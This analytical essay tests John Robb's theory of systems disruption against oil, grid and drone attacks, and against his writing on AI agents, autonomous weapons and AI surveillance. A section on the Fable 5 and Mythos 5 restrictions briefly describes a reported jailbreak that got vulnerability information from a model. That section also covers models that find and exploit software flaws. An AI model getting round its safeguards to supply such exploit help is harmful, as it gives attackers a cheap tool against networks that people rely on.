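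The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013), in *When Technology Overtakes Security*, wants societies to plan for surviving even the loss of a city. But he doubts that resilience provides "anything but additional time", because the attackers' technology keeps improving. After a power cut or a pipeline break, defenders mostly need time for crews to make repairs. His objection is stronger for weapons that do irreparable damage.

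A large grid can also make a place resilient, because it can bring in power from hundreds of kilometres away, which a town relying on its own panels can't do. Ukraine has needed both decentralisation and a large grid since Russia began bombing its power stations in 2022. It has installed many small generators, which are harder to destroy than a few big plants, and imported electricity from the European Union over one of the largest interconnected grids in the world.

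### Oil and power since 2007

The Niger Delta came closest to what Robb described. From 2006 a loose alliance of militants, the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta, attacked pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, at times shutting down a quarter or more of Nigeria's oil output. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty with monthly payments, and production recovered. The government later cut the payments, and in 2016 a new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, drove output down from about 2 million barrels a day to around 1.4 million, the lowest in more than two decades. Nigeria went into recession that year, although low oil prices also contributed.

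This was systems disruption on a national scale. The attackers gained from it by bargaining with the state for a share of its oil money, which gave them a reason to let the oil flow again. The rest of the world had plenty of oil in 2016 and hardly noticed.

Attacks on American substations have done much less. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Repairs cost more than $15 million and took about a month, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. The utility needed four days to reconnect them all, but the failure didn't cascade.

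The forecast about Saudi Arabia got an unusually direct test. According to a summary of the book on the bookseller Powell's site, one simple, successful attack there could shut down the world's oil market. Al-Qaeda's 2006 attack on Abqaiq, the country's main oil-processing plant, failed, and Robb told Joyner that success would have meant $100 oil. On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit Abqaiq and an oilfield, stopping 5.7 million barrels a day, about 5 per cent of world supply. The oil price rose by almost 15 per cent on the next trading day, to about $69. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, kept customers supplied from storage while it made repairs, and the price was back to its earlier level in a little over two weeks. Aramco managed this recovery as a highly centralised company. The attackers weren't a small group either. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, though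 Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility.

We have estimates of both the cost and the damage of Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries in early 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) puts repairs at tens of millions of dollars per plant, whereas early estimates had been in the billions. Each raid cost $1–5 million per site. If a $3 million raid does $30 million of damage, the return is ten to one. Russia also lost up to $15 a barrel on oil it had to export as crude instead of refining. If that applied to the whole fall in refining between January and April, about 300,000 barrels a day, the loss was at most $4.5 million a day. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Ukraine may have chosen to hit many refineries lightly, instead of a few hard, partly for publicity.

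The Houthis gave Robb a better example. They began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and the number of ships using the Suez Canal fell by about half the following year. *Disrupting Everything* (Robb, 2024) calls the canal "a ghost town". That is an exaggeration, but an armed movement with cheap drones had redirected a large part of world trade, and Western navies couldn't restore the canal's traffic. Most of the cargo still arrived, after a longer and more expensive voyage around Africa. The Houthis also govern Yemen's capital and receive weapons from Iran, so they don't quite match the book's guerrillas, who had little interest in governing.

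### Drones and the Iran war

The wars in Ukraine and Iran have made Robb much more confident. In July 2026, he wrote in *Drone Hedgehogs* (Robb, 2026) that medium-sized powers with drones had fought superpowers to a standstill. His initial emphasis had been almost the opposite when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February.

Robb (2026), in *The Disruption Doctrine*, argued that America itself had adopted systems disruption. US forces had captured Venezuela's president in January and then helped kill Iran's senior leaders. Robb treated the leaders as critical nodes whose removal could collapse a state, and called the method cheap, safe and repeatable. He inferred the doctrine from these operations and cited no official statement of it. He was also careless with some of the history, listing Ismail Haniyeh, who led Hamas, among the Hezbollah leaders Israel killed.

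The method failed in Iran, as Robb recognised. On 1 April he wrote that Iran's decentralised defences were intact after a month of bombing and the loss of its prewar leadership. This fits his older view that killing leaders achieves little against a dispersed enemy, but it counts against his suggestion a month earlier that a few strikes could bring down a state.

He did better on shipping. In *The Disruption Doctrine* he predicted that Iran wouldn't need a formal blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most Gulf oil, because drones could make the passage too risky for commercial ships. An opinion piece in Baird Maritime, a shipping publication, reported that this is roughly what happened. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas, and people had long assumed that only a strong navy could block it.

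"Drone Deterrence", a post of 20 March, explains why Robb thinks Iran gained from this. On 18 March Israel bombed the processing plants of Iran's South Pars gas field. Iran responded by hitting Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest complex for exporting liquefied natural gas, and other energy sites in the Gulf. According to Robb, Washington threatened Iran in public but privately pressed Israel to stop. He concludes that Iran had deterred further attacks on oil and gas production by threatening damage that neither the Gulf states nor the United States could accept.

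That is plausible, but Robb wrote this only a day or so after the strikes. On 23 March, Grey Swan, the investment newsletter that had republished his earlier post, reported that President Trump had ordered a five-day pause in strikes on Iranian power plants and energy infrastructure. American attacks on energy targets were evidently still possible, though the pause may also mean the threat was working.

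Robb's figures vary in quality. He cites Qatar's announcement that it had lost 17 per cent of its export capacity for three to five years. This is an early estimate by the owner of the damaged plant, but if it is even roughly right, the damage will last far longer than the damage at Abqaiq did. He gives no source for Ukraine's production of about 7 million drones a year, most of them short-range, or for Iran's 80,000 to 120,000. Wartime governments have reasons to exaggerate such numbers. His claim on 1 April that drone attacks were costing the world economy tens of billions of dollars a day looks too high. World output is roughly $300 billion a day, so a loss of $20 billion would be 6 or 7 per cent of it, about twice the fall in output during the pandemic in 2020. He may have been counting falls in share prices.

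By July he was writing that Iran had "undisputed control" of Hormuz. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that Iran could stop other countries' ships from using the strait safely. The effects lasted. In late July DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that American petrol averaged $4.09 a gallon and that analysts attributed this to drones. Americans had paid more in June 2022, when the average passed $5. Robb had warned that losing even 5 per cent of supply for long enough could cause a global recession or a financial crash. As the war began, CleanTechnica (2026) argued that an oil shock does less harm now than in 1979, when inflation was already high and people expected it to stay high.

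Cheap drones also put the defender at a disadvantage. DroneXL compares a Shahed drone, which costs about $20,000, with the $4 million Patriot missile often used to shoot one down, a ratio of 200 to 1. The comparison is a little unfair, since the missile is good value if it saves a refinery worth billions, but no country can afford enough missiles to protect every refinery and substation.

Disrupting one supplier also helps the others. *How A $2,000 Drone Is Draining $100M Of Oil Daily*, from the London defence institute RUSI, quotes an analyst who said the Iran war had roughly doubled Russia's monthly energy revenue, from about $9 billion to $19 billion. Ukraine's strikes kept Russia from earning even more. By then Ukraine could reach much further than in 2024. In *Oil as Achilles Heel*, the environmental writer Bill McKibben describes a raid on Russia's largest refinery from more than 2,500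 kilometres away.

### Small groups or medium-sized states?

"Drone Deterrence" restates the book's thesis in three points, on cheap technology, networks and decentralised command. Robb adds that small groups now range from terrorists to small states.

The bracketed change is a large one. Iran has about 90 million people. The "drone hedgehog" that Robb describes in July, named after a defensive formation of strongholds that support each other, needs a protected network of launch sites, mass production of drones, and the ability to keep hitting important targets far away. Iran had tunnels, factories, ballistic missiles and a long coastline beside the strait, none of which a group hiding in a city has. The book's guerrillas also survive by staying below the level that provokes massive retaliation, whereas Iran had to withstand it.

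The wars therefore support Robb's economic argument more than his political one. Cheap weapons can do enormous damage to networks, and dispersed forces are hard to destroy from the air. But the main beneficiaries so far have been states that can build thousands of drones, whereas Robb argued in 2007 that states would lose ground to everyone else. The Houthis are the best evidence that non-state groups also benefit, but they have a state sponsor and control territory.

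The hedgehogs also depend on globalization, which Robb, in the book, expected this kind of attack to end. He notes that both Ukraine and Iran rely on chips, motors and batteries from China, whose manufacturers will sell to both sides in a war. World trade did stop growing faster than the world economy after 2008, but the main causes were the financial crisis and, later, tariffs, the pandemic and sanctions on Russia. Robb's own explanation has changed. In June 2026 he wrote, without mentioning guerrillas, that globalization was in retreat across the West because countries were putting their own prosperity and cohesion first to avoid economic decline and social chaos.

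Hormuz is the closest thing to the shock Robb had in mind in 2007, when he feared that governments would give up economic integration to protect themselves. According to Baird Maritime, the Gulf states are instead rushing to build thousands of kilometres of pipeline around the strait so they can keep selling oil and gas to the rest of the world.

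## How Robb applies the theory to AI

In 2016, a decade before Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, Robb was urging the American military to take autonomous weapons seriously. He worked as an outside expert for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and wrote a concept paper on autonomous warfare. The paper covered what autonomy is, how it would change fighting, and what it would mean for command, training and weapons development.

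In a post of April 2026, Robb recalls that the paper suffered "a death of a thousand revisions" in the Pentagon, though nobody there attacked it openly. Non-technical readers thought it was science fiction, and technical ones thought the weapons would be impossible to build or not much use. Others worried that a passage would annoy a particular general or threaten an expensive weapon system. Many disliked even the word "autonomy", because it implied that people would no longer be central to war. Robb believes the paper still started the conversations that later changed minds at the Pentagon, though he is judging his own work.

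Robb says the change came almost overnight. He reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had $225 million for fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, over 240 times as much. He cites no document for either number, Congress can cut the request, and part of the increase may be money that other offices used to spend. Robb attributes the change to the failure in Iran, because he thinks a large bureaucracy rethinks only after a failure too big to ignore. That can't be the whole explanation, since the request came about six weeks after the war began and departments normally spend much of a year preparing a budget. Robb himself had noted in October 2025 that the Pentagon had just announced a strategy for mass-producing drones.

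In *Autonomous Weapons*, Robb (2025) envisions a weapon that could take a spoken or written mission order and decide for itself how to carry it out. He thinks it would need three AI systems: one to navigate, one to supply trained reflexes for surviving and attacking, and a modified language model to interpret the order and make decisions. The language model would make those decisions by running an "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd that Robb often uses.

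Much of this comes from the book. A mission order sets the goal and leaves the method to the unit, much as a plausible promise does for insurgents. Developers could test a new tactic in simulation and download it to weapons already in the field within weeks or days, a faster version of the copying in Iraq. The weapons would also run on cheap, widely available models, as the book's guerrillas might have used a games console, and Robb writes that "what we currently have is enough."

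Robb is advising the United States here and doesn't discuss what his argument implies for everyone else. If older models that anyone can download are good enough for an autonomous weapon, guerrillas can use them too, and limits on the newest models come too late to prevent it.

### Agents and a new middle class

In the book, superempowerment meant a small group's power to do damage. In *The AI Middle*, Robb (2026) applies the idea to earning a living. He thinks millions of people are building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and that these agents "superempower" them.

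Robb's example is the man who repairs his pellet stove. The repairer has loaded his annotated manuals into an AI agent, which also searches repair forums and checks eBay, Amazon and suppliers for parts. With its help, he can diagnose a fault quickly, pull up the schematics and quote a reasonable price. Robb expects such agents to become reliable enough to work like employees, and valuable property for whoever trained them. Americans once built wealth from farmland and later from their homes, but home ownership has fallen from 69 per cent in 2004 to 65 per cent. He hopes owning agents can support the next middle class.

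That would take new laws. The builder would own the agent, and the company supplying the underlying model couldn't train on or copy it. Each agent would automatically become a company owned by its builder. Every AI company would need an active human participant, and one person could run only a limited number of AIs. Employees would get a stake in the agents they help their employers improve. These proposals would require rewriting large parts of company, property and labour law, though Robb calls them "a few simple changes". He was asking this of a government he had accused six weeks earlier of colluding in the looting of the country.

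I'm also doubtful about the comparison with land, which keeps its value because nobody can make more of it.

A rival repairer can load the same manuals into an agent, and once several have done so, competition may lower prices until most of the gain goes to stove owners. Robb answers that the best agents are idiosyncratic and serve niches only their builders can see. Robb's point probably holds for the repairer's own annotations, but less so for his eBay searches.

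The agents also depend on somebody else's model. On the podcast Trust Revolution, Robb warned that centralised services will learn from their users and then compete with those users, and said people should therefore build agents they control locally. He estimated that in roughly ten years the gap between people who have paired up with AI and those who haven't will become unbridgeable.

By May 2026 Robb was describing what would happen if a few wealthy people owned most of the AI agents. He compared it to Rome after the Second Punic War, when rich landowners used slaves to replace the citizen farmers who had filled the army. Landless men took the farmers' place as soldiers. They were loyal to their generals, and civil wars followed. Robb's worry is that a republic can lose its political foundations when its elite no longer needs most citizens' labour. Historians dispute how far slave estates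 displaced Rome's small farmers.

### His forecasts of AI progress

In October 2025 Robb wrote that AI models were improving more slowly despite massive investment. He thought AI was unlikely to start improving itself at an ever-increasing rate in the short to medium term. He also wrote that efforts to build agents that stay coherent had "hit a wall", because the agents were usable for hours but not for days or months. In *Autonomous Weapons*, from the same month, he called artificial general intelligence a potential dead end.

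Robb was wrong about the slowdown. When the research institute Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent, and scores have since risen far above that.

By June 2026 Robb was writing about "rapid improvements" in autonomy. He said leading models could complete tasks of about 16 hours without oversight, but gave no source. Such figures usually come from METR, an independent evaluator, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If Robb's figure is of this kind, it measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model that fails half of them still needs checking.

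Robb was more accurate about what companies would sell. He predicted that they would turn from pursuing intelligence to offering autonomous, sociable AIs. Agents did become a major product, but the companies also kept pursuing intelligence.

### Networked tribalism and the Long Night

Robb's more pessimistic argument starts from his work on Iraq. The Voices of VR podcast episode *Networked Tribalism* follows his thinking from open-source insurgency to the Occupy Wall Street protests, Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and then online tribes. In the OODA Loop interview *John Robb on Hyper Networked Tribes, Digital Sovereignty, Digital Identity, Digital Rights*, he says that people online face too much information to read closely, so they scan it for pieces that match a pattern they already hold.

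Members of a tribe build its pattern together, around a shared enemy. They treat every news item as more evidence of how bad the enemy is, which Robb thinks lowers the barriers to killing people outside the tribe. Unlike a plausible promise, opposition to an enemy has no obvious end. Iraq's insurgents could have gone home once they had driven out the Americans.

Robb uses the idea to explain the attempts to kill Trump and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. His evidence is thin. He writes that every assassin's manifesto is full of this pattern matching, but Thomas Crooks, who shot at Trump in July 2024, left no manifesto. His list of attacks also omits the murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, in June 2025.

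What Robb calls the Long Night would follow if one tribe captured both the government and the main online networks. He was using the phrase by January 2019, when he published an anonymous friend's piece, reproduced in Exopermaculture's *The Long Night Is Coming* (2019). At first he worried mostly about technology companies banning people. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he compared a ban to attrition warfare, because it physically removes an opponent from the fight. In City Journal's interview *The Dark Side of the Global Village*, he predicted an "automated tyranny" that would use AI to reduce all conversation to a "narrow, sterile orthodoxy".

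In *The Long Night Returns*, Robb (2025) argues that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter only delayed this. He expects the "Blue Network", his name for the online tribe opposed to Trump, to win power in 2028 and use regulatory pressure on Musk's companies to force him to step back from the platform.

AI would then turn surveillance into a service that a government could switch on. It would start with censorship, as AI systems analysed every conversation and image, eventually in real time. Next, developers would train AIs to discourage or block unapproved conversations, affecting about a billion people who use them as tutors, therapists and friends. Finally, an AI "minder" would watch each person, predict their behaviour, score them and punish them, for example by making them unemployable or limiting their access to public services.

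East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. If software can do most of that work, a small group can control a whole population. This is similar to the superempowerment in the book, but here the people in charge gain leverage by controlling a network instead of breaking it. According to the notes to the Trust Revolution episode, Robb thinks companies have already built all the components and that a government needs only "the political will or the political mistake to turn it on".

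Robb uses "alignment" here to mean ideological conformity. AI safety researchers use the word for getting a model to act as its developers and users intend, whatever their politics. The two meanings overlap in practice, because the training that teaches a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack could also teach it to refuse to discuss an election. Robb is therefore right to ask who chooses what a model refuses. But a surveillance state would also need alignment in the researchers' sense. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) points out that we have no technical way to verify an AI system's integrity. A government that gave every citizen an AI minder would have that problem with every minder.

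Robb's present-day examples are weaker than his general argument. He says the Long Night is advancing in the European Union and illustrates this with 30 arrests a day for offensive speech in Britain, which left the EU in 2020. He describes the EU's $140 million fine on X (formerly Twitter) as pressure to open its data. The EU did cite researchers' access to data, but it also objected to misleading verification badges and a poor advertising archive.

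Robb is inconsistent about whether anything can stop AI-enabled tyranny. In *The AI Middle*, he calls widespread ownership of agents a "bulwark" against it. On Trust Revolution, he said that Bitcoin, encryption and decentralised networks probably couldn't counter a state using AI surveillance. Personal agents might do better by giving people enough economic power to resist politically. But Robb would need to explain why a government that could cut people off from their jobs and public services couldn't also cut them off from their agents.

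### A hollow state without nationalism

In June 2026 Robb connected the Long Night to the hollow state, which he had once defined by its loss of territory and services. He now writes that states become hollow when they discard nationalism. Citizens transfer their loyalty to competing tribes of race, religion or foreign allegiance, and the tribes' quarrels make government incoherent and corrupt. The state loses its legitimacy and uses networks and AI to hold on to power. By this definition most countries are hollow, though he names China as an exception.

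China is a difficult exception because it already censors and monitors its population more extensively than almost any other country. If a strongly nationalist state has come closest to the Long Night, a lack of nationalism can't be a necessary cause of it. Robb could reply that hollow states develop a Long Night in a different way, but nationalism would still offer little protection against one.

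His main case is Britain, where he believes the government suppressed news of assaults by immigrants and so drove discussion onto social networks. He gives no figures for the assaults. His figure of 19 per cent for "non-assimilating immigration" looks like the share of residents born abroad, which doesn't measure whether they have assimilated.

Robb also changed his mind about the outcome within two weeks. On 17 June he called tyranny "the only thing a hollow state can do". On 30 June he wrote that hollow states were "starting to act like nations again", and gave Washington's new controls on AI as an example.

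### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Those controls concerned two models from the AI company Anthropic. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 was an unlocked version for trusted partners. In *Locking Down Autonomy*, Robb (2026) reports that the government judged the models' hacking abilities a national security risk and barred foreigners from using either model, and that Anthropic then shut off both for everyone.

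Other accounts agree on the main facts. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software maker Mozilla, adds that the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he reports that Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling access for all customers.

The danger is more contested than Robb suggests. He writes that the government feared models that could find and exploit flaws "at a torrential pace", and that Fable 5 did so through a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. Let's Get Spatial's *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown* describes a demonstration that seems only to have obtained information from the model about a handful of vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who reportedly reviewed Amazon's report on the demonstration, questioned whether it was a jailbreak, because defenders need this kind of help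 from models.

Robb thinks the real purpose was to reserve the gains from AI for "incumbent elites". In his view, the heads of AI companies exaggerated the danger so that the government would limit competition, especially from models that anyone can download. Skilled users now supervise three to five AIs at once and often claim to be 10 to 100 times more productive. If only some people can use the best models, their lead will grow as they learn.

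That is a reasonable account of how restrictions could entrench an advantage, but it doesn't establish the motive. The order took away a leading incumbent's best products, which seems an unlikely way to protect it. Robb writes that by the end of June, Mythos 5 was available again to about 100 vetted organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating over Fable 5, whose users would have to show identification. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public. So the general lockout he feared hasn't lasted, although the leading companies still keep stronger models to themselves.

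Others share his concern about concentrated power, which applies whatever the motive. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that a government can use safety measures as political leverage over companies, and that countries relying on American models now know they could lose them at any time. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic has also shown that it can restrict what others do with its models. Anyone who builds a business on a personal agent, as Robb recommends, faces the same risk.

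Yet the theory in *Brave New War* is also one of the better arguments for restricting access to AI models. It holds that cheap tools let a few people cause enormous losses by breaking networks, and a model that finds and exploits software flaws is such a tool. It lowers the cost of an attack, and most of the networks Robb wrote about in 2007 run on software. He lists stopping "rogue actors" among the government's aims, but he doesn't say how he would stop them without restricting access.

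Robb's description of the models supports this argument. He writes that they could find a flaw and then exploit it fully, in up to 32 steps. An attacker with such a model would need fewer skilled people. But Robb is describing what the models can do, not how much harm small groups have done with them.

The effect of a ban would also be temporary. Schneier on Security assumes that other leading models are no more than a few months behind and open models less than a year. A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair their software, but if Moussouris is right, they need capable models for that too.

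The need for repairs partly supports both sides, since it is a reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from attackers for as long as possible and to give it to far more defenders than a list of 100 organisations can include. In 2007 Robb proposed spreading the means of recovery among towns and households. The equivalent here would be helping the thousands of people who maintain software to find and fix its flaws. That requires broad access for defenders, but not the release of every model to everyone on the same day.
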